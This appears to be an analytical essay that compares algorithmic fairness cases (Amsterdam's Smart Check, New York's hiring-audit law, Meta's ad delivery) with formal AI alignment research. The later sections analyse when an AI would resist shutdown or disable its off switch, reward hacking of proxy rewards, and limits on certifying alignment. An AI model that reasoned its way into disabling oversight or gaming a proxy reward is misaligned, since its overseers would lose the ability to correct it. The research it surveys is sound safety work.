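The work then seems to have stopped, partly because the definitions conflicted and nobody could say when to prefer one to another. Linn wrote in 1976 that the models had built-in values that needed open discussion. Petersen and Novick thought that criteria based on group parity could legitimise the discrimination they were meant to correct, and proposed that institutions state how much they valued equal opportunity and then maximise expected benefit. Looking back in 2001, Cole and her colleague Michael Zieky added that the public's idea of fairness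 often conflicted with the profession's. Hutchinson and Mitchell conclude that interest died as researchers concentrated on identifying fairness unambiguously and lost touch with the practical needs of politics and law.

The specialists in testing did not turn to studying institutions. Cole and Zieky wrote that their profession had struggled to decide what responsibility it bore for the misuse of tests, and had generally not acted strongly against it. One earlier case can't settle what happened after 2016, but it counts against the idea that a theorem is enough to turn a field toward institutions. Algorithmic fairness had a shared conference from the start, with lawyers and social scientists among its organisers, which the testing field apparently lacked.

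Two practical methods outlived the search for a definition. One is differential item functioning, which Janice Scheuneman introduced in 1979. It checks individual questions. A question passes if people of equal ability, usually measured by total test score, are equally likely to answer it correctly, whatever their group. If 70 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of another get a question right among people with the same total score, the test's designers look for the cause and may drop the question. Test designers still use the method, but it can miss a bias that affects every question, because the total score would be biased too.

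The other method was more ambitious and did not last as long. In 1981 the United States Employment Service introduced race-norming without public debate, ranking each person who took its test only against others of the same ethnic group. By the mid-1980s the practice was highly controversial, and Congress banned it in the Civil Rights Act of 1991.

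## What each approach has achieved in practice

Narayanan judges the algorithmic fairness movement "only minimally effective" at preventing harm from automated decisions. He includes researchers, civil rights groups and journalists in the movement, so his judgment covers both metrics and institutional criticism. Few organisations let outsiders check what their systems do, but a handful of cases are documented well enough to test his claim.

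### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam had good reason to be careful after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Officials had used an algorithm to create risk profiles, and the state wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

Amsterdam's welfare department began designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) presents a joint investigation of the project by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. At the time, more than half of the city's investigations of welfare applications found no wrongdoing. Investigators could demand bank records and in some cases visit homes unannounced, and payments could be late during an investigation. Officials wanted to investigate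 fewer people, find errors in a larger share of those cases, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

The model scored each application on 15 features, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for these traits, such as postal codes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model whose workings people can inspect, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

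Amsterdam tested its welfare fraud algorithm for bias using the false positive share, the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by the group's size. Officials wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the figures for the first version of the model.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
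|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 35% | 53% |
| False positive share | 14% | 18% |
| False positive rate | 26% | 44% |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 67% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants. On the fourth, a flagged Dutch applicant was more likely than a flagged non-Dutch applicant to have done nothing wrong. The measures conflict because the two groups differed in how often an application deserved investigation. These figures imply rates of 47 per cent for Dutch applications and 60 per cent for the others. The COMPAS scores had the same pattern for a similar reason.

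The city's measure also has a drawback. In a group with a higher base rate, a smaller proportion of members have done nothing wrong, so the same false positive share means that each of them is more likely to be wrongly flagged. If both groups had a false positive share of 15 per cent, the false positive rate would be 28 per cent for Dutch applicants and 37 per cent for non-Dutch applicants.

In May 2022 the city ran the model on about a year of recent applications, and staff re-examined the flagged cases without consequences for the applicants. The model was 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than Dutch nationals, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag non-Western nationals as Western ones. It was also 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do, and found that they tended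 to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women.

The analysts then reweighted the training data so that Western applicants with real errors and non-Western applicants without them counted for more. This weakened the link the model had learned between a non-Western background and error. Afterwards the false positive shares of the two groups were almost equal. In internal tests, the model was also 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in predictive value between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew, and so did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined. Lighthouse Reports calls the wider gap in predictive value mathematically guaranteed. This overstates the impossibility theorems, which rule out equality on every measure but allow several to improve at once.

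Some of the strongest objections came from the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients, advocates and others. Its comments led the city to drop several variables, including age. After three meetings the council still wanted the project stopped, and wrote in March 2022 that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens". It estimated that about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent and considered an algorithm disproportionate to the problem, an objection that would apply even to an unbiased model.

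Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that correcting for migration background could still leave migrant women worse off. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, and officials went ahead.

In a mid-2023 pilot, the model screened nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. The bias had also reversed. The model was now 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimates that it spent €500,000, plus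 €35,000 for Deloitte.

The model probably produced too many flags because more than half of its training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of beneficiaries. Suppose a pattern of features is three times as common among people with errors as among people without. If half of all applicants have errors, an applicant with that pattern has a 75 per cent chance of having one, well above the cut-off. If 7 per cent do, the chance is 18 per cent. A higher cut-off would have reduced the number of flags. Nobody has explained the reversed bias, and some of it may be chance because there were so few applications.

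The city's tests proved more useful than its correction, which worked on old applications but failed on new ones. The tests exposed bias in both the first model and the caseworkers' decisions, and showed that the pilot had failed. They gave Groot Wassink a reason to stop when the Participation Council's objections had not been enough.

Amsterdam then went back to relying on its caseworkers. The city's own analysis found that they wrongly flag more women and Dutch nationals, as the model had done in the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called the return to caseworkers "a bit like no decision". The city has promised a report on the caseworkers' bias but has postponed it several times. Its public Algorithm Register lists Smart Check under the title *Researchworthiness* and marks the model as out of use. But the entry, last edited in September 2025, still lists more equal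 treatment and better accuracy than staff among the model's advantages.

### Bias audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must commission an independent audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants.

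The audit reports an impact ratio for each sex, each racial group and each combination of the two. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance. The women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8, which is the 80 per cent threshold in the federal guideline on hiring tests. For tools that score candidates, the audit compares the shares of each group that score above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool.

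Few employers have published bias audits under New York City's Local Law 144. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The investigators could not conclude that the other employers had broken the law, because it lets employers decide whether it applies to them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, so two companies could use the same software and only one would need an audit.

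Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits, since the fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, while a published disparity could lead to a much more expensive discrimination suit. Good results in published audits are therefore hard to interpret. In one set of 13 audits, 96 per cent of the impact ratios were above 0.8, but employers with worse figures may have kept them private.

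Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits and found 116 from the law's first 16 months. These covered about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report found that more than 98 per cent of the Fortune 500 use software to track applicants. Many audits also lacked data on applicants' race or sex, which can hide a disparity. For example, if 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.9. If another 50 applicants did not state their sex, but all were women and 10 of them advanced, the true ratio would be 0.73.

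*Auditing Work* (2024), based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concludes that New York City's AI hiring law has failed to create an effective auditing regime. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews.

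Enforcement may improve. The responsible department has a new commissioner, a larger budget and a new research division, and the law firm WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Even without enforcement, the law has led some employers to avoid such tools altogether, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*. It is unclear whether applicants benefited, because no law requires employers to disclose bias among the people who screen applications instead.

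Narayanan complains that vendors publicise bias audits but not evidence that their products predict job performance. Full compliance would not fix this, because the impact ratio, a version of statistical parity, does not measure how well a tool predicts performance. He adds that employers use such tools mostly for low-paid work, such as retail and call centres, and seldom to hire psychologists or software engineers. If the tools are arbitrary or demeaning, poorer people bear most of the harm. An audit of one tool cannot detect this because it compares only the people who applied through that tool.

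### A simulation of bail decisions

The formal approach has better evidence from research on bail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues compared judges' decisions with an algorithm's predictions. In a passage that Narayanan quotes, they report that using the predictions could cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without changing the jailing rate, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. Either could be done while also reducing racial disparities.

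These effects are large, but they come from a simulation. The researchers had to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if judges had released them. The results also depend on courts following the algorithm, and Kentucky's judges responded to the same recommendation in very different ways. Narayanan cites another study, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in which only 10 per cent of judges beat the algorithm's predictions when they overrode it. Those judges seemed to use information that the algorithm lacked. So most overrides probably reduce accuracy, but banning them would also prevent some good decisions.

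The simulation and the hospital study by Obermeyer and colleagues both suggest that better prediction can reduce disparities. In the hospital study, a better label considerably narrowed the racial gap. Neither study establishes what happened to defendants or patients after an institution adopted the change.

### Meta's housing ads

Meta has used a fairness metric on a very large scale. Journalists, civil rights auditors and academics had shown that its software could deliver ads unevenly by race and sex even when advertisers had not asked for this. In 2022 Meta settled the US Department of Justice's allegations of discrimination and agreed to change how it delivers housing ads.

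The resulting Variance Reduction System compares the people who see an ad with the people who could have seen it. For each group, Meta calculates the eligible ratio, which is the group's share of all recent ad views among users who fit the advertiser's targeting, and the delivery ratio, which is its share of the views of this particular ad. The variance is

½ × the sum over groups of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|.

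If men and women each make up 50 per cent of an ad's eligible audience, but men receive 40 per cent of its views and women 60 per cent, the variance is 10 per cent. The system then raises or lowers the ad's bids in Meta's automatic auctions to bring each group's share of views closer to its share of the eligible audience. The settlement requires a variance of no more than 10 per cent by sex for 91.7 per cent of housing ads with at least 1,000 views, and by estimated race for 81 per cent of them.

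Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system from outside by buying pairs of identical ads and declaring one of each pair as a housing ad to switch the system on. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the racial variance was above 10 per cent without the system and below 10 per cent with it, falling below 5 per cent in 15 pairs.

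This result is partly built into the method. Outsiders cannot see Meta's eligible ratios, so the researchers estimated them from the average delivery of ads with the system on, and those ads will tend to be close to their own average. The raw figures are more convincing. When an ad for a hair product was aimed at equal numbers of Black and white users, its audience was 60 to 65 per cent Black without the system and 43 to 44 per cent Black with it.

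Meta had voluntarily extended the system to employment and credit ads. When the researchers declared the hair ad as an employment or credit ad, its audience was still 55 to 60 per cent Black. They tested only this one ad, three times in each category, but the contrast with housing suggests that the legal targets for housing ads made a difference.

Housing ads improved, but across all the pairs, ads with the system on reached 9.8 per cent fewer people on average, and advertisers paid 12 per cent more to reach each person. In four of six tests with the hair ad, fewer people in both groups saw it. Philosophers call this levelling down, because it produces equality by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other.

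Imana and colleagues split a $20 budget into four $5 ad campaigns, for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. For the same money, these generally reached more people in every group than Meta's system did. Few advertisers know enough about their audiences to target ads this way, but Meta could do it for them.

The settlement's metric also has loopholes. It counts views, not people, so an ad that 100 men see once and one woman sees 100 times counts as perfectly balanced. It also gives every campaign equal weight, whatever its size. If the 19 per cent of campaigns allowed to exceed the limit for race were the largest ones, about 79 per cent of all views could escape the limit, judging by the sizes of political ads. Imana and colleagues do not claim that Meta does this. An outside firm checks compliance using summary figures from Meta, which also pays for the review.

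The metric worked by its own standard, but using it had a downside that it did not measure. Narayanan counts this case among the few in which discrimination research identified a problem and a company then at least partly fixed it. He stresses that companies would not have acted without public scrutiny and legal action or the threat of it.

### Withdrawn systems and procedural rights

Critics who ask whether a system should exist at all can point to several that have been shut down. Rotterdam, for example, used a model to score welfare recipients for risk of fraud. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the model ranked people partly on their clothing and fluency in Dutch, and targeted single mothers with migrant backgrounds.

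It is harder to establish who deserves credit for ending it, because sources disagree about when Rotterdam stopped using the algorithm. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes write in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that the city discontinued it in 2023 after Lighthouse Reports exposed it. But *rotterdam risk score*, a web page about the model, says it was used from 2017 to 2021. If those dates are right, the investigation did not end the algorithm's use, though it may have prevented the city from bringing it back.

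Van Schie and colleagues also argue that anyone who had examined the model's categories with Dutch welfare history in mind could have identified the bias before the city used the model. That is plausible for a model with such crude inputs. This kind of examination would have helped less with Smart Check, whose designers had removed the obvious categories and whose bias changed direction between tests.

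The journalists who exposed Rotterdam's model obtained its code and training data through freedom of information laws and tested how it treated different groups. Their case against it relied on the kind of disparity that fairness researchers measure. Amsterdam's official reason for stopping was also bias, not the Participation Council's argument about fundamental rights.

Critics have had less success winning procedural rights, such as explanations and appeals. Narayanan thinks the lack of these rights caused much of the harm when governments used software to accuse people of welfare fraud. He also thinks decision-makers resist these rights more than they resist statistical corrections. Appeals require staff, and saving on staff is a major reason to automate. He has repeatedly seen vendors promise full automation and then, after errors, point to fine print that makes a human responsible for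 the final decision.

Local Law 144 added one right: employers must tell applicants about an automated tool and explain how to request another form of assessment. But an employer need not grant the request unless another law requires it, for example to accommodate a disability. Amsterdam's plan for Smart Check had stronger protection, because one employee would check each flag, a second would investigate, and a third would make the final decision. This reduced the risk of an automatic refusal, but applicants could still face a needless investigation.

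Research contributed to these changes, but how much is uncertain. Amsterdam's technique for reweighting its data came from academic work, as did some of the evidence against Meta's ad delivery. The pressure came from lawyers, journalists and public officials. Narayanan has a low opinion of the movement's overall results, but he calls its persistence in demanding accountability a notable achievement.

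### The missing comparisons

None of these cases compares the two approaches directly. No city has corrected a model in some districts, reformed the welfare process in others, and measured what happened to applicants in each. In New York, *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers cannot tell whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination, increased it, or merely made it harder to monitor. In *Local Law 25* (2026), the New York City Council has since ordered a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees.

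The available cases are also unlikely to be typical. Amsterdam gave journalists its models and documents and ran the journalists' tests on confidential data, whereas Rotterdam and the French social security agency told Lighthouse Reports that they had never tested their models for bias. A method that succeeds or fails inside a company may leave no public evidence.

Some critics fear that small corrections make deeper reform less likely. Narayanan considers this hard to test, and the cases here do not settle it. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of Amsterdam's city council, recalled a colleague suggesting that the money for Smart Check could have paid for more staff to meet welfare recipients in person. De Zwart proposed software to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. The city tried neither as an alternative to Smart Check, so nobody knows whether either would have done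 more good.

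## Formal models of agents in alignment and their proven limits

Much of the formal work on AI alignment takes an agent-theoretic approach. It treats an AI system as an agent, meaning anything that chooses actions to serve a goal, and proves results about how it would behave. Formal work on fairness starts instead from a table of decisions about people. Researchers disagree about the alignment target, which is what the system should be aligned with. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) follows the philosopher Iason Gabriel in listing instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values as candidates. Most formal models represent the target as a number that the agent tries to maximize.

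In the standard model, the agent is always in some state, and its actions can move it to another. A reward function R gives a number for taking each action in each state. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, possibly with some randomness. The value of a policy is its expected total reward:

J(π) = the sum over all states s and actions a of R(s, a) × F(s, a)

Here F(s, a) is the average number of times the policy takes action a in state s. Most versions give later rewards less weight. If a robot earns 2 points for cleaning a kitchen and 1 for an attic, a policy that cleans the kitchen three times and the attic once has a value of 7. Reinforcement learning trains software by searching for policies with higher values.

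A poorly chosen reward function can produce absurd behaviour. A robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for picking up dirt gets the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt and picking it up again.

### Assistance games

Designers might avoid such mistakes if the machine did not treat its reward function as certain. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed what researchers now usually call an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same world, and both receive the human's reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state s, their actions a_H and a_R, and what the human wants, θ. The human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and revises these probabilities as it observes the human. It should help her get what she wants rather than want the same things for itself. For example, if it learns that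 she wants coffee in the morning, it should make coffee for her.

In one of their examples, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she considers only her own two items, she makes two staples. A robot that expects this from anyone who prefers staples, and has no other information, will then make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 0.02 less, but a robot that takes this as a sign of near-indifference will make 50 of each, worth 50.

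Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that methods which assume an expert acts as if the robot were absent are not, in general, the best way to learn what someone wants. The human can do better by teaching the robot than by simply doing the task well. The robot therefore needs an accurate model of how people behave as well as a list of things they might want. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the framework used in the proof, also assumes that the human knows θ, the parameters of the reward function, and that θ stays the same. Großmann objects that behaviour is incomplete evidence of what people value, and that AI systems may change the preferences they are supposed to serve.

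### The off-switch game

A machine with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small assistance game to find out when this reason disappears. The robot has a plan, and it can carry it out without consulting the human, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or announce the plan and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

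Suppose the robot gives the plan a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −5. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4. If the robot waits, and the human always knows whether the plan is good, she allows a good plan and stops a bad one, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Waiting is better by 2, the expected harm that the off switch prevents.

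Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved this in general. If the human chooses rationally, waiting is never worse than the other options, and it is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the plan is good or bad. The result changes if the human makes mistakes. The table shows the expected value of each option for a given probability that she chooses correctly, which is the same for good and bad plans.

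| | Always right | Right 90% of the time | Right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Wait for the human | 6 | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If she is right less than 75 per cent of the time, the robot serves her better, by its own calculation, by disabling the switch. The more confident the robot is that the plan is good, the more reliable she has to be for it to leave the switch working. If it gives the plan a 99 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 1 per cent chance of being worth −5, she has to be right about 99.5 per cent of the time. If it is certain that the plan is good, it prefers to act at once if there is any chance that she will make a mistake. The result therefore depends on the assumption that the human's choices track what is good for her, and the robot's uncertainty determines how closely they must do so.

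Human error is not always a reason to want a stronger switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child a big red off button. They also use a more realistic kind of error, in which people seldom go wrong when much is at stake. If the robot's estimate of the plan's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

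Δ = σ² × (how strongly the human's choice responds to the plan's value) − |μ| × (the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess).

Greater uncertainty raises the first term. But designers cannot simply make the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no information about what people want is of little use to them.

The game also assumes that the robot can learn about the plan's value only from the human's decision. With another source of information, the robot might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and two colleagues also found that when people are not perfectly rational, a robot that acts on its estimate of their preferences can do better for them than one that obeys. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes this difficulty and concludes that obedience and benefit to the human trade off against each other.

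The human in the original game also knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption and found that an AI system may avoid shutdown even when it wants only to help a perfectly rational human. Suppose four out of five plans that look bad to her are in fact bad. She is right to press the switch when she sees one, but if the system can see that this plan is good, it helps her more by going ahead. She cannot distinguish this from a malfunction, which makes the result worrying for a safety device. Garber and colleagues also found that limited communication can make the system defer less.

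### Agent foundations

Assistance games assume that a machine can reason well about its goal and its surroundings. Agent foundations researchers tried to work out what such reasoning would involve. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein set out the programme in 2014 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. They asked how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself, how it should treat mathematical claims it has not had time to check, and when it could trust a more capable successor. They hoped to understand these problems in principle before anyone built a system too powerful to correct by trial and error.

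In 2015 Soares, Fallenstein and two colleagues tried to adjust an agent's goal to make it corrigible, meaning that it would accept correction, including shutdown. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best result was an agent that was indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

The programme has not produced the general theory it sought. MIRI turned mainly to policy and public communication in 2024. By 2026 it was calling on the world to "stop AI development altogether" until someone solves the alignment problem, in a statement that Großmann quotes. Formal research on shutdown continues elsewhere. *The Veto Variable* describes a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley for agents with incomplete preferences. Such an agent would have no preference between running for a longer or shorter time, so it could accept shutdown without being uncertain about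 its goal. Other researchers have proved guarantees of corrigibility for restricted kinds of goals and bounded how often errors in learning or planning could make those guarantees fail.

### Criteria that conflict

Formal models also let researchers prove that some hopes for alignment cannot be met. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) sorts such proofs by how they work into five categories, including trade-offs and intractability. Sorting them by what they rule out is more useful for a comparison with fairness. Some show that criteria conflict, some that a substitute for the real goal will fail, and some that no test can reliably certify a system.

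The theorems most similar to the fairness theorems come from population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes with different numbers of people. Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2018) applied several of them to AI. The simplest, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, uses four conditions. An example of how they conflict starts with 1,000 people who all have excellent lives, at a welfare level of 100.

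1. Raise them all to 101 and add a million people whose lives are barely worth living, at a level of 1. Everyone who was there before is better off, and the new lives are worth living, so the outcome is no worse.
2. Replace this population with an equally large one in which everyone has a level of 2. If enough people were at the bottom, removing the inequality makes the outcome at least as good.
3. Raise everyone from 2 to 3. This is better.
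4. A small population with excellent lives is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living.

Steps 1 to 3 imply that the last population is better than the original 1,000 people, but step 4 implies that it is not. No complete ranking of outcomes can satisfy all four conditions, so no reward function that ranks outcomes can either.

Learning the ranking from people does not help, because people who find all four conditions attractive will make choices that go round in the same circle. One way out is to give up a condition, as some philosophers do when they accept that a huge population with poor lives could be best. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a controversial choice into a powerful system, and prefers to let the system leave some comparisons undecided. He proved that it must leave at least two undecided, because any three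 of the steps together settle the fourth. A system can also assign probabilities to the possible rankings. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four conditions, so at least one condition must have at least a 25 per cent chance of being violated. With more conditions in the circle, this minimum falls to one divided by their number.

Eckersley suggests that a system with undecided preferences could ask for supervision, choose at random or do nothing, and admits that none of these is ideal. He also conjectures that powerful agents certain of their goals will try to disempower others, while uncertain ones will mostly leave them alone. The conjecture resembles the lesson of the off-switch game, although in that game the human's reliability also mattered.

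Eckersley cites the theorems of Chouldechova and of Kleinberg and colleagues as results of the same type, and the resemblance is strong. In each case the conditions are attractive individually but provably incompatible, and the proof gives no basis for choosing which one to drop. But the fairness conflict disappears if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, while no fact about the world would remove the conflict in population ethics, because its conditions apply to every possible population. The population ethics theorem matters most for a system with broad power over the future, since a system that never has to compare populations of very different sizes may never face this conflict.

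A more immediate problem arises when companies train chatbots on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Suppose five people compare three answers. Three rank them A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the other answers. But B wins seven of its ten comparisons, and A wins only six. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into scores, therefore gives B the highest score.

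According to Großmann's summary, *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that standard methods of combining preferences into a reward function can violate basic consistency axioms. Ge and colleagues also designed methods that satisfy more of the axioms, so their work supports changing the standard methods but does not show that every method must fail. But majority preferences sometimes form a circle, and then no ranking can follow them all. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule satisfies all of a short list of reasonable conditions. Eckersley notes that Arrow's theorem depends on constraints that may not apply to AI, such as having no way to compare one person's preferences with another's.

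Developers also want chatbots to be helpful without being harmful. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) models this problem as a game between an attacker, a defender and an AI that gives public advice. If the AI cannot tell the attacker from the defender, Großmann explains, any advice that fully helps the defender also helps the attacker. Advice on closing a security hole, for instance, can reveal where the hole is. Like the fairness theorems, this conflict has an exception for good information, because an AI that could identify attackers and advise defenders privately would avoid it.

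### Proxies that fail

A different group of results concerns a single goal and an imperfect substitute for it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of available policies in opposite orders:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If J₁ is the true reward and J₂ the proxy, moving from policy π′ to policy π raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. One example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values each clean room equally, but the designer may reward the robot for cleaning only some of them.

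| What the robot cleans | True reward | Proxy: attic and bedroom | Proxy: attic only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Attic, half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Kitchen always, attic 40% of the time | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, since it scores the first row higher than the second. The proxy that rewards the attic and bedroom is safe as long as the robot doesn't choose at random whether to clean a room. It may miss an improvement, but it never scores a worse policy higher. If the robot can choose at random, this proxy is hackable too, because it scores the third row higher than the fourth.

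Skalse and colleagues proved that this is typical. If the available policies include some policy and every small variation in its probabilities, two reward functions can be unhackable only if they rank all the available policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. This is because a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action. In a space with one axis for each of these frequencies, value under a given reward function rises in a fixed direction. Unless the directions for two reward functions match exactly, some small change in policy raises value under one and lowers it under the other. Considering only policies that score well on the proxy, or only policies with almost no randomness, does not avoid the problem.

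The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. It also counts every reversal, however small or unlikely. For example, a dishwashing robot could in principle solve climate change while leaving the dishes dirty, and the theorem would count this as a reversal even though no training process would produce that behaviour. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, and cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising a flawed proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. The theorem is therefore best read as a warning that a proxy is almost never safe under unlimited optimisation. Experiments are needed to show how much optimisation is too much.

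Designers can avoid this problem by limiting the system to a finite set of policies, for which an informative proxy that is safe to optimise nearly always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the original proof by adding a condition that excludes a rare special case. The proof does not show how to find a safe proxy, or whether it captures enough of the real goal to be useful. Designers can also stop optimising early, tolerate small losses, or have the system imitate people instead of maximising a reward.

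Even with the right reward, an agent can have wrong beliefs about what its actions will do. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that this leads to a similar problem. If the set of policies is large enough, the agent's world model will almost inevitably rank some policy above another that is actually better. Limiting the agent to finitely many policies does not always prevent this error here, but the paper derives a limit on how far ahead the agent can plan while keeping the error within a chosen size.

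These results are closer to the case of the hospital algorithm that predicted the cost of care instead of illness than to the COMPAS dispute. Nobody values the proxy for its own sake, and designers would drop it if they could write down the true reward. ProPublica and Northpointe, by contrast, each thought that fairness required their own criterion.

### Tests that cannot certify every system

Even with the right goal, someone has to check that a system pursues it. Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that no test can be sound, complete and tractable when alignment depends on behaviour across an unlimited range of inputs. A sound test never passes a misaligned system, and a complete test never fails an aligned one. A tractable test finishes in a reasonable time, meaning one that grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size.

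One of the argument's two parts uses known results about computation. For common types of neural network, checking that a property holds for every input is NP-hard, so no method is fast in all cases unless P = NP, which most experts doubt. For systems that can run any computer program, Rice's theorem of 1953 implies that no method can give the right answer in every case, however long it runs. Agarwal notes that deployed language models have fixed limits on memory and precision, so only the NP-hardness result applies to them.

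The other part is that tests may not distinguish an aligned system from a misaligned one. Suppose each system takes a number between 0 and 1 and answers "yes" if it is above some threshold, and a system counts as aligned if its threshold is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values, so testing them at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9 cannot distinguish them. A sound test, which never passes a misaligned system, must therefore fail the aligned one too. Adding more test inputs narrows the gaps between them but does not close them all.

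This second argument is weaker than it looks, because the proof covers only examiners who see a system's answers. An examiner who could read the threshold would know which system was aligned. Reading the billions of parameters in a real network is much harder, and the NP-hardness result still applies to anyone who tries, but the difficulty is computational rather than a lack of evidence.

Any two of the three properties are compatible, and Agarwal matches existing methods to what each gives up.

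| Property given up | Method | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Tractability | Exact solvers | Correct verdicts for small networks and limited inputs, sometimes after a very long time |
| Completeness | Quick mathematical bounds on a network's outputs | No false certificates, but many systems or inputs stay uncertified |
| Soundness | Benchmarks and simulated attacks | Fast results for any system, without a guarantee |

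In an experiment with a tiny network, a method of the second type certified 49 per cent of the region where the network was supposed to be safe. When Agarwal extended the check to 64 per cent or more, the result was inconclusive.

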